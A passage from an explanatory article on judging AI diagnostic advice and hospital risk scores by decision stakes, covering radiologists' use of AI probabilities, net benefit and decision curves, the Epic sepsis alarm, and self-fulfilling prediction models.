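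Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. Readings improved when the AI's probability was below 0.2, and when the radiologist had been unsure without it. They got worse when the AI's probability was between 0.2 and 0.6, and when the radiologist had been confident that the finding was absent. In that 0.2 to 0.6 range, radiologists raised their probabilities after seeing the AI's, although the best use of both opinions would on average have lowered them.

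Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 of the same radiologists across 15 findings. Seeing the AI's probability made readings about 2.9 points worse when it was 20 to 40 percentage points too high, and about 2.7 points better when it was too low by the same amount. Yu and colleagues warn that this doesn't show how the AI affects radiologists' thinking, because the AI's errors may be correlated with other features of a case. But the pattern suggests that inflated probabilities could cause much of the harm. Patel, in *Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Follow-up Recommendations in Chest Radiography*, also found that AI assistance made these radiologists more likely to recommend treatment or follow-up.

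### How much depends on the measure

The distance from a yes/no verdict is a questionable measure because, unlike the Brier score, it doesn't reward honest probabilities. Suppose the true chance of a finding is 20%. A radiologist who says 20% has an expected distance of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. One who says 5% has a smaller expected distance, 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23. If the AI corrects an overconfident 5% to 20%, the correction will look like harm on this measure.

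That can't explain all the harm in the middle range, because wrong recommendations also became more common there. But counting wrong recommendations treats a missed finding and an unnecessary follow-up as equally bad. The radiologists' recommendations matched the specialists' verdict 73.2% of the time. Never recommending follow-up would have matched it about 85% of the time, but would have missed every case that needed follow-up. From the radiologists' choices, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the typical radiologist considered a miss about twice as bad as an unnecessary follow-up.

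The researchers repeated the analysis with other standards. In the table, negative values mean that readings came closer to the standard, and standard errors are in brackets.

| Standard | Average distance with X-ray alone | Change with AI | Change with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' yes/no verdict | 0.226 | +0.003 (0.004) | −0.009 (0.004) |
| Specialists' average probability | 0.183 | −0.006 (0.003) | −0.007 (0.003) |
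| Specialists' verdict, clear cases only | 0.138 | +0.007 (0.004) | −0.004 (0.004) |
| Other participants who had the history | 0.214 | +0.008 (0.004) | −0.014 (0.004) |
| Other participants who had only the X-ray | 0.208 | +0.019 (0.004) | +0.003 (0.004) |

Radiologists did not gain much from the AI under any of the standards. The comparison with clinical history is less certain, because the AI and clinical history helped about equally when the standard was the specialists' average probability. The bottom row partly reflects how the researchers built its standard, since a radiologist who moves towards the AI's estimate tends to move away from the estimates of colleagues who never saw it.

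The AI's rank also depends on who sets the standard. It beat 78% of radiologists when the specialists set the standard, but only 43% or 48% when the other participants did.

### Two errors in combining opinions

To explain the results, Agarwal and colleagues use a model of how people combine evidence:

log(final odds) = b × log(R) + d × log(own odds).

R measures the strength of the AI's evidence as how many times more common the AI's number is among patients with the finding than among patients without it. The radiologist gives weight b to the AI's evidence and weight d to their own opinion. A radiologist who combines the two correctly has b = d = 1. They also calculate R only from patients about whom they would have had the same opinion, because the AI's number may provide less information, or different information, once they have seen the X-ray.

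Radiologists can give the AI too little weight, so that b is smaller than d. The paper calls this error automation neglect. They can also work out R from all patients, which treats the AI's number as independent of their own opinion even though both come from the same image. The paper calls this signal dependence neglect.

Suppose a finding has a base rate of 15%. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%, and then a calibrated AI gives 20%. For patients in general, 20% is evidence for the finding because it is above the base rate. It raises the odds from 0.15/0.85 to 0.2/0.8, so R is 1.42. But this radiologist has already counted the shadow, and the AI's lower estimate suggests that the shadow looks less serious than they thought. If the finding is present in 25% of cases with this pair of estimates, the correct R is 0.78, and the radiologist should go down from 30% to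 25%.

If a miss is twice as bad as an unnecessary follow-up, the decision threshold is 1/3. The table shows what happens with each error, using the weights of 0.26 and 0.88 that Agarwal and colleagues estimated for the radiologists.

| How the radiologist combines the opinions | b | d | R | Final probability | Follow-up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 25% | no |
| Gives the AI too little weight | 0.26 | 1 | 0.78 | 29% | no |
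| Treats the opinions as independent | 1 | 1 | 1.42 | 38% | yes |
| Makes both errors, with the estimated weights | 0.26 | 0.88 | 1.42 | 34% | yes |

Without the AI, the radiologist would have stayed at 30% and not recommended follow-up, which was the right decision. A radiologist who treats the AI's number as independent evidence recommends an unnecessary follow-up, even though the AI is calibrated and its number was lower than the radiologist's. This can happen even with perfect human alignment. An evaluator who counted changed decisions, as with the monsoon forecasts, would mistake this one for a success.

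Underweighting alone can't cause this. If R is correct, d is 1, and b is between 0 and 1, the radiologist's probability moves toward the correct value but stops short of it. If it crosses the threshold, the correct value is past the threshold too. So every decision that changes is better on average, and the only loss is that some decisions that should change don't.

A radiologist who treats the opinions as independent has no such protection, because the wrong R can push their probability too far or in the wrong direction. A weight d below 1 can also do some harm, because it pulls the radiologist's own opinion towards 50%. With d = 0.88, an opinion of 32% becomes 34% before the AI's advice has any effect.

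The model with both errors fitted the data much better than models in which radiologists allowed for the overlap. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by what treating the opinions as independent would do:

- In 22.5% of readings, it would move the radiologist in the wrong direction. Seeing the AI increased the distance from the standard by 0.042.
- In 25.1%, it would move them in the right direction without going too far. The distance fell by 0.095.
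- In the other 52.4%, it would move them in the right direction but could go too far. The distance rose by 0.032.

Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to about 0.002, which is why the average looks like no effect at all.

The evidence for underweighting is weaker. When the researchers replaced the radiologists' unaided probabilities with recalibrated ones, the estimated weights were nearly equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own opinion. The model that leaves out the overlap still fitted best. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of what the AI's numbers meant. Inflated probabilities could easily cause such a misunderstanding.

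Radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI's was close to zero. This doesn't fit another possibility the researchers considered, that radiologists only ever revise upwards, perhaps because they fear being sued for a miss.

### Sending each case to the AI or to a radiologist

If radiologists can't use the AI's number well, a hospital could let the AI decide some cases and give the rest to radiologists without showing them the number. Agarwal and colleagues compare three options for each value a of the AI's number: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist with the AI. They choose the option with the lowest total cost,

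m × V(a) + T.

V(a) is the average loss from wrong decisions, measured in missed findings, when the AI's probability is a, and m is the dollar cost of a missed finding. T is the cost of the radiologist's time, which is $10 per patient, or zero if the AI decides alone.

A radiologist is therefore worth involving only if they reduce V by more than 10/m. If a missed finding costs $100, the reduction must exceed 0.1 per patient. For airspace opacity, unaided radiologists have an average loss of only about 0.124. Few cases leave room for a reduction that large, so the AI should decide nearly all of them. If a missed finding costs $10,000, any reduction above 0.001 is enough.

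When misses are costly enough, radiologists handle 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's probability. This split gives the best decisions and also saves $4.90 of the $10 per patient. It works because the AI alone did better than radiologists using it when its probability was near zero, while radiologists did better than the AI when its prediction was uncertain. If radiologists combined the AI's probability with their own judgment correctly, many more of them should see it, but the AI would still decide 21% of cases alone if each miss cost $10,000.

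These figures are for one finding at a time, but an X-ray can show several. If the AI is sure about the lungs but not the heart, a radiologist still has to look at the image, and the hospital may save little time. Agarwal and colleagues accept that their method works best when the treating doctor asks about one particular finding. They also note that radiologists may read differently once the system changes what they expect of their cases. Radiologists who know they get only the difficult cases, for instance, might become more cautious.

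The radiologist Curtis Langlotz, who also collaborated on the experiment, objects to replacing radiologists even when the AI is more accurate. In his example to Knowable Magazine, an AI finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists find 90%, but the radiologists would catch some of the 5% that the AI misses. If the misses were independent, the two together would miss only 0.5%. The true figure is probably higher, because a faint nodule is hard for both to see. Still, splitting cases between the AI and radiologists by the AI's probability has a real drawback, since no radiologist would look at the nodules that the AI confidently misses.

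Automation also changes who oversees the AI. Regulators have mostly approved AI tools that support a doctor, who remains responsible for the diagnosis. When the AI decides alone, responsibility would presumably pass to whoever set the rule for automating cases, though Agarwal and colleagues leave the question of liability to others. The person who set the rule would need to know that the AI's probabilities are accurate near the decision threshold, because no radiologist would correct them. An AUC of 0.85 can't show this, because it measures only how well the AI ranks cases.

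### Can training or a different display help?

The radiologists in the experiment had little time to become familiar with the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Across 117,063 scans, the AI gave a yes/no answer instead of a probability. If it detected a clot, it moved the scan to the front of the queue and marked the suspicious area with a heat map.

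In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. The drop could mean that they learned the AI was usually right, or that they stopped checking it carefully. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues have not yet estimated the AI's causal effect on diagnoses or health, so these results neither confirm nor contradict the experiment's main finding. The results do suggest that reluctance to follow an AI can fade with use, though some radiologists still rejected half of its flags years later.

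A yes/no flag has the same drawback as ECMWF's single forecast, because it applies one threshold to every patient. A heat map could be more useful, since it might show a radiologist whether the AI's output is based on the shadow they have already noticed. Yu and colleagues suggest testing such explanations, which their radiologists didn't have. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a small study, with ten readers and 100 chest cases, in which the model's confidence and the reader's expertise affected how readers used advice from language models.

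Software could also combine the AI's probability with the radiologist's, like the formula that reached an AUC of 0.88. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that radiologists might then misreport their beliefs to influence the result.

Another possibility is to train radiologists to judge their own accuracy better. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data for all 227 radiologists and 15 findings, counting any probability above 50% as a diagnosis. Average accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. Among radiologists who were equally accurate without help, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from the AI. When the gap between confidence and accuracy was one standard deviation smaller, the gain was 0.49 percentage points larger.

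This is an association, and Martin's measure compares only averages. When Martin used ECE instead, the association was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. The 50% cut-off is also a poor match for the stakes. Most of the findings are rare, so calling every one absent would have been right about 94% of the time, more often than the radiologists were with or without the AI.

About 48% of radiologists improved with the AI on the two main findings, but years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would benefit. Yu and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals may have to test each radiologist with and without the AI, on cases like those they will see, before deciding who should use it.

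## Hospital risk scores judged at the point where doctors would act

Hospitals use risk scores to decide who should have a biopsy, start a drug or get an urgent visit from a nurse. Researchers have mostly judged these scores by AUC, which measures how well a score ranks patients, and less often by calibration. Neither shows whether patients would do better if doctors acted on the score than if they treated everyone, or no one. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) proposed a way to measure this using only the stated risks, the outcomes and the risk at which a patient would choose treatment.

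### Net benefit

That risk, the decision threshold, shows how a patient weighs the two possible mistakes. Suppose a man would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008) explains that he must consider a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at 20% are 1 to 4.

*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the general rule. Let B be the gain from treating someone who has the disease, and H the harm from treating someone who doesn't. At a risk of p, treatment is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)H. The two sides are equal at the threshold t, so H/B = t/(1 − t). Net benefit counts each true alarm (TP) as 1, subtracts H/B for each false alarm (FP), and divides by the number of patients n:

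net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

The cost-loss model leads to the same formula. A true alarm saves L − C and a false alarm wastes C. The ratio of the two, C/(L − C), equals t/(1 − t) when t = C/L. Net benefit is therefore the average saving compared with never acting, in units of L − C. (Relative economic value rescales the same saving so that the better default scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 1.)

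For the overseer of the three software reviewers, t is 0.02, so a false alarm counts 1/49 as much as a true one.

- With reviewer A, the overseer holds 50 harmful and 50 harmless changes, for a net benefit of 0.050 − 0.050/49 = 0.049.
- With B, the overseer holds all 1,000 changes, for 0.077 − 0.923/49 = 0.058.
- With C, the overseer holds 74 harmful and 326 harmless changes, for 0.074 − 0.326/49 = 0.067.

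This order matches the overseer's losses of 1,450, 1,000 and 550, but ECE and the Brier score both rank A above B. C's lead of 0.009 over B is equivalent to catching nine more harmful changes per 1,000 with no extra false alarms.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, next to the curves for treating everyone and treating no one. Treating no one always has a net benefit of 0. Treating everyone has a positive net benefit when the threshold is below the base rate and a negative one when it is above.

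*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a score beats treating no one when the disease is more common than t among the patients it flags, and beats treating everyone when the disease is less common than t among the rest. These conditions are the two limits of Richardson's value curves for yes/no forecasts, and reviewer A fails the second.

### The same AUC with a different net benefit

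Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, simulated scores that rank patients as well as a calibrated score but state the wrong risks. In their main example, 20% of patients have the disease and the AUC is 0.76. They shifted every patient's log-odds by the same amount, which leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged. The table gives the net benefit in that example when the stated odds are correct, 2.7 times too low, or 2.7 times too high.

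| Threshold | Correct risks | Risks too low | Risks too high | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.126 | 0.103 | 0.117 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.026 | 0.010 | −0.029 | −0.333 | 0 |

At a threshold of 10%, the score that understates risk does worse than treating everyone. It gives a risk of 10% to patients whose true risk is 23%, so patients whose true risk is between 10% and 23% go untreated. About 11% of untreated patients have the disease, which is above the threshold. The score that overstates risk does harm at a threshold of 40%, where only 36% of the patients it flags have the disease.

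Underestimates are therefore most dangerous to patients who want treatment even at a low risk, and overestimates are most dangerous to patients who want it only at a high risk. At a threshold equal to the base rate, both scores lose more than a third of the possible net benefit. They still beat the defaults, which perform worst at that threshold.

Risks can also be too extreme, usually because the developers fitted the score too closely to a small set of patients. Such a score can do harm on both sides of the base rate. When the risks were too close to the base rate, Van Calster and Vickers found a lower net benefit but never any harm. This makes sense because such a score mostly leads doctors to do what they would have done under the better default.

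Van Calster and Vickers also give a real example, a model that predicts the chance that a patient's abdominal lymph nodes contain only benign tissue after chemotherapy for testicular cancer that has spread. Surgeons often remove these nodes, but this doesn't help patients who have only benign tissue, so surgeons could use the model to spare some patients the operation. The model was fitted to 150 Norwegian patients, and its AUC was 0.85 in those patients and 0.77 in 315 patients from Indiana. But its probabilities were too extreme in Indiana, where 27% of patients had benign tissue, compared with 52% in Norway.

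A surgeon who thinks that leaving cancer behind is four times as bad as a needless operation should skip surgery only when the chance of benign tissue is above 80%. In Indiana, the model did worse than operating on everyone at thresholds from 65% to 90%, a range that includes this surgeon's threshold. It also did worse than operating on no one at thresholds up to 15%. After recalibration, it no longer did worse than operating on everyone or on no one.

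The model could be useful to this surgeon even if it was miscalibrated at risk levels away from the decision threshold. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves that, if the true risk rises with the score, no recalibration can raise the net benefit of a score that is already calibrated at that threshold.

A higher AUC can't make up for errors that move patients across the threshold. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (2023) describes two models for men considering a prostate biopsy. The Sunnybrook model had an AUC of 0.67 and the PCPT model 0.61. But Sunnybrook underestimated risk at thresholds below the base rate of 41%, and Van Calster and Vickers report that it was harmful at some of those thresholds. PCPT overestimated risk and was harmful at some thresholds above the base rate. A man who would have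 a biopsy at a 20% risk has a threshold in the range where Sunnybrook underestimated risk.

### The Epic sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. They reported in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) that the model was poorly calibrated and had an AUC of 0.63. It raised an alarm in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases.

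The alarm therefore caught 843 cases. Sepsis occurred in 12.1% of the stays with an alarm and 5.4% of those without, so checking patients when the alarm sounds is better than checking everyone or no one only at thresholds between those two figures.

| Threshold for checking a patient | Check when the alarm sounds | Check everyone | Check no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0 |
| 8% | 0.008 | −0.015 | 0 |
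| 15% | −0.006 | −0.098 | 0 |

Even this comparison makes the alarm look more useful than it was, because doctors were already looking for sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time. If the alarm helped only these patients, staff had to check 38 patients to help one. That is worthwhile only if the burden of one check is less than 2.6% of the harm prevented by helping one patient.

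Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. The definition matters to the overseer, though, because a warning is of little use once a doctor has acted. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later evaluation in which the model did no better than chance when it used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment.

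In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. It remained useful when the researchers counted only warnings that came before doctors first suspected sepsis. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version.

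The new scores are still hard to compare with a decision threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) note in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that the score runs from 0 to 100 but isn't an absolute probability. A nurse who would check any patient with a 10% risk of sepsis therefore can't just set the alarm at 10.

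The results also depend on what counts as one alarm. Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version, without local adjustment, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. When they counted each patient once, the AUC was 0.86 and 14.5% of alarms were right, or six false alarms for each true one. When they judged the score every hour by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and about 4% of alarms were right, or 24 false alarms for each true one. The nurse with a 10% threshold would benefit from the alarm if it meant one check per patient, but not if every alarm meant another check.

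### When staff can check only so many patients

Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alarms to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. They recommend silencing repeat alarms, which leaves fewer alarms but doesn't make them more accurate. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, silencing a patient's alarms for eight hours cut the AUC to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alarm often silenced a later, correct one.

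Staff may not have time to check every patient above the threshold. If a nurse can check only ten patients in a shift, the best use of the score is to pick the ten with the highest risks, so only the ranking matters.

A fixed number of checks can achieve much more at one hospital than at another. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026) describes a model that predicts deaths within 30 days among intensive-care patients. When the model could flag only 10% of patients, it flagged 52% of those who died in one dataset and 34% in another. To catch 90% of the deaths, it had to flag 37% of patients in the first dataset and 75% in the second.

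But the hospital also has to decide how many nurses to employ. That depends on whether the next patient on the list has a high enough risk to justify another check, which the hospital can tell from a calibrated probability but not from a ranking.

The table illustrates the difference with the software reviewers, giving the overseer's total loss if there is time to hold only a fixed number of changes. Some losses are averages because the overseer picks at random among changes that a reviewer gives the same probability.

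| Changes the overseer can hold | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,450 | 1,450 | 1,450 |
| 400 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 550 |
| As many as the stated probabilities justify | 1,450 | 1,000 | 550 |

If the overseer can hold only 100 changes, all three reviewers are equally good, because each ranks the same 100 at the top. If the overseer can hold 400, C is far better because it can tell which of the other 900 are riskier. A and B rank the changes identically, so their losses are the same at any fixed capacity. Their losses differ only when the overseer has to choose how many changes to hold. With A's figure of 0.01, holding another change appears to prevent a loss of only 0.5 while adding a loss of 1, so the overseer stops at 100. With B's figure of 0.03, it appears to prevent a loss of 1.5, so the overseer holds all 1,000 and loses 450 less.

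Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. When there is a fixed quota, they recommend ranking measures such as AUC or the share of correct alarms among the top K cases. When each case can be decided separately, they recommend net benefit if the threshold is known and the Brier score or a similar score if it isn't. They also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on yes/no classifiers reported accuracy, which amounts to assuming a threshold of 50%.

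Some hospitals could do without alarms. *Prioritising deteriorating patients using time-to-event analysis* (2024) proposes giving staff a ranked list of patients to work through as time allows, but acknowledges that a list can't replace an alarm when a patient's oxygen level is falling fast.

### How to test a score against the stakes

An overseer can combine these checks into one test:

1. **Name the decision.** Specify what staff will do when the score is high, and which outcome, over what period, that should prevent. The period matters a great deal. The sepsis alarm needs 21 to 35 alarms per case over the next 12 hours, but only 4 to 8 over the whole hospital stay.
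2. **Get a range of thresholds from the people who bear the costs.** They needn't think in probabilities. Van Calster and Vickers give the example of a doctor who would do no more than five biopsies to find one cancer, which implies a threshold of 20%.
3. **Compare net benefit across that range.** Compare acting on the score with acting always, acting never and continuing current practice.
4. **Check calibration near the threshold.** Compare stated and observed risks just above and just below it, then check the event rates among all flagged and all unflagged cases.
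5. **Report the uncertainty.** Hoessly recommends bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the same patients and recalculating net benefit each time.

A risk score may be well calibrated only at risks too low for doctors to act on. *A local outpatient practice-level prediction model for short-term psychiatric emergency presentation* (2026) reports good agreement between stated and observed risks from 0 to 3%, and some overconfidence at higher risks. The paper counts the harm of a false alarm as about one eleventh of the benefit of a true one. By the usual formula, doctors would then act at a risk of about 8%, which is above the range of good agreement.

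Net benefit can also be more uncertain than it looks. For the first Epic alarm at a threshold of 8%, the 38,455 stays give a net benefit of 0.008, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.0065 to 0.0096 if the stays are independent. A hospital that tested the same alarm on 1,000 stays would have a margin of error of about 0.009 either way, so it couldn't tell whether the alarm was better than checking no one.

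### Why rare harms need so many cases

Step 4 is hardest when the harm is rare. Suppose an adviser states a risk of 1 in 1,000, and the overseer wants to know the true frequency to within half that value, with 95% confidence. The usual formula for the number of cases is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²,

where p is the frequency and d is the margin of error. With p = 0.001 and d = 0.0005, n is about 15,000. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, it is about 150,000. These are only the cases that received that stated risk. If the adviser gives it to one case in ten, the overseer needs ten times as many cases in total.

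Even 15,000 cases would include only about 15 harms, so the formula is rough. If the overseer observed 15 harms, a more exact calculation would put the true risk between about 0.6 and 1.6 in 1,000.

But the software overseer may not need to know the risk this precisely. The overseer holds a change only if its risk is above 2%. If 150 changes rated at 1 in 1,000 cause no harm, the overseer can be about 95% confident that their true risk is below 2%, which is enough to let such changes pass. The large samples are necessary when the threshold is close to 1 in 1,000, as it would be for a change that could destroy a company's records.

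Overall scores are little help with rare events. *Developing and Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm* (2026) describes a model that predicts opioid use disorder, which 0.53% of patients developed during the prediction period. At first, the model overestimated the risk and had a Brier score of 0.09. Recalibration lowered this to 0.01, but predicting a 0.53% risk for every patient would also score 0.01 after rounding.

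The paper also reports a net benefit of 0.0026, or 2.6 extra cases found per 1,000 patients after allowing for false alarms. It used a threshold of 0.9% because that cutoff flagged the tenth of patients with the highest risks. That choice also made a false alarm count 1/110 as much as a true one. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary when the threshold doesn't reflect the real harms and benefits of a decision.

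### Who sets the threshold?

Hospitals usually choose the threshold for a sepsis alarm, sometimes with advice from the vendor. After the Michigan study, Epic said a higher setting would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That would reduce interruptions, but the alarm had already missed two thirds of sepsis cases at the lower setting. Nurses bear much of the burden of false alarms, while missed cases harm patients, so a threshold that suits one group may not suit the other.

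Choosing a setting by the share of cases it catches does not resolve this conflict. In Wong and colleagues' study, the settings that caught 60% of sepsis cases produced between about three and nearly seven false alarms for each true one, depending on the site. Meeting the same target therefore takes much more work from nurses at some sites than at others.

For decisions like surgery, each patient may have a different threshold. A decision curve can still be used if each patient reads it at their own threshold. The dispute is about how to combine patients into a single number. *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* (2016) proposes a weighted average of net benefit over the range of thresholds.

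Flores and colleagues object that net benefit measures different patients in different units. Suppose two men both rate a missed prostate cancer as a loss of 100, but one rates the burden of treatment at 10 and the other at 50. A true alarm saves the first man 90 and the second 50, yet net benefit counts both as 1. Multiplying each man's net benefit by 1 − t before averaging puts the two on the same scale.

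This correction assumes that all patients lose equally from a missed cancer and differ only in how they feel about treatment. An 85-year-old with a slow-growing tumour may lose much less than a man of 50. No formula can resolve these differences, so a hospital that reports one average should also show the results for patients at each end of the range.

### New ways to score AI at plausible thresholds

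The ordinary Brier score averages over every threshold from 0 to 1, including many that no patient would choose. Flores and colleagues propose a version that covers only a plausible range, from a to b. Any stated risk below a counts as a, and any above b counts as b, because everyone in the range would act the same way on the original number as on the replacement. The score is then

[average of (y − clipped risk)² − average of (y − clipped y)²]/(b − a),

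which is the average loss from wrong decisions for users whose thresholds are spread evenly over the range. (Clipping the outcome y in the second term removes the part that even a perfect forecast would have.)

They tested it on four models that predict breast cancer. Doctors can offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk, but published risk thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. One model, whose training concentrated on a 2% threshold, had the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. But for thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, its average loss was about 18% lower than theirs. A developer who chose by the ordinary Brier score would have rejected the best model for deciding whether to offer tamoxifen.

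The proposal in Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, also allows for differences in the base rate between hospitals. If a disease looks the same everywhere but is more common in some places, a score's odds need to change in proportion to the odds at the base rate. In the testicular cancer example, a stated 80% chance of benign tissue in Norway would become 58% in Indiana, well below the surgeon's 80% threshold. (The probabilities were also too extreme, so this correction alone would not have been enough.)

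The measure averages net benefit over a chosen range of base rates, for a fixed ratio of error costs. An AI adviser needs to be calibrated only over the range of probabilities that could affect a decision at one of those base rates. The method can't help if the disease itself looks different in the new hospital, and someone still has to supply the range of base rates and the costs.

Flores and colleagues applied the approach to predictions of death in intensive care. The model was better at ranking African American patients by risk than white patients, so it had a higher AUC for them, but its probabilities for them were badly miscalibrated. The researchers could compare the sizes of these two effects because the approach put both in the same units. They caution that the public dataset included too few African American patients to show whether the pattern holds more widely.

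## Predictions that change the treatment, and so the outcome

Calibration and net benefit compare a risk score with what later happens to patients. But once doctors act on the score, the score itself affects those outcomes. A model can then harm patients while still looking accurate, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

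Their hypothetical example is a cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the centre to treat fewer people. The centre decides to treat only those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is now treating patients who don't benefit instead of those who would.

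### More deaths and a better AUC

Suppose the centre has 100 patients with each kind of tumour (the figures are invented). With slow-growing tumours, 80% survive six months whether or not they get radiotherapy. With fast-growing tumours, 50% survive with radiotherapy and 25% without it. The centre treats anyone whose predicted survival is above 60%.

| | Before use | After use | After use, model updated |
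|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: predicted and actual survival | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% |
| Fast-growing: predicted and actual survival | 50%, 50% | 50%, 25% | 25%, 25% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.174 |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Deaths among 200 patients | 70 | 95 | 95 |

Using the model causes 25 more deaths, yet the AUC rises because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. With only two predicted values, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors with the higher prediction and the share of deaths with the lower one. The AUC is (80/130 + 50/70)/2 = 0.66 before the model is used and (80/105 + 75/95)/2 = 0.78 afterwards. The Brier score doesn't change, because a forecast of 50% has the same squared error whether the patient lives or dies.

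Only the calibration error shows a problem, and people usually respond to miscalibration by updating the model on recent data. The update brings the ECE back to zero and improves the Brier score, but it doesn't help the patients. The new prediction of 25% even looks like a stronger reason not to treat them.

Intensive care could have the same problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If the model predicts survival below 10% for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, they stop getting ECMO and their survival may fall further. ECMO may later improve enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital won't find out because it no longer uses it on them.

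These examples show possible harm, but neither documents it in a real hospital. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used only simulated data. In some of the simulations, harmful models raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. Ian Simpson, a biomedical informatics professor quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, said such models were not yet widely used in the UK's National Health Service.

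### What a change in AUC means

A model's AUC can fall because its predictions led to treatment that worked. Suppose that, without treatment, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients have a heart attack. Doctors start giving the high-risk group a preventive drug, and heart attacks in that group fall to 10. The model's AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.50, and its 40% prediction for the high-risk group is now four times the observed rate. If a hospital withdrew the model for poor performance, those patients might go untreated and have 30 more heart attacks.

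Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means if doctors previously treated everyone or no one, the model divides patients into two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment then changes, so the change in AUC shows whether that group's outcomes moved closer to or further from the other group's.

| Treated before | Treated with the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
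|---|---|---|---|
| everyone | those with a good predicted outcome | harm | benefit |
| no one | those with a good predicted outcome | benefit | harm |
| everyone | those at high risk | benefit | harm |
| no one | those at high risk | harm | benefit |

They suggest that the Epic sepsis alarm's poor results could be read this way, although a low AUC could come from either a successful alarm or one that never worked. They recommend this analysis only for finding out afterwards whether a model did harm, when nobody tested it properly beforehand. They prefer a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. A simple before-and-after comparison could mix the model's effect with the effects of other changes in care. They also criticise guidance from US and European medical regulators for concentrating on predictive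 performance after a model goes into use.

### Calibrated before and after use

The second result concerns calibration. Suppose the model is calibrated on past patients, so its prediction for each group is that group's event rate under the old treatment policy. Once doctors use the model, the rate in each group changes by

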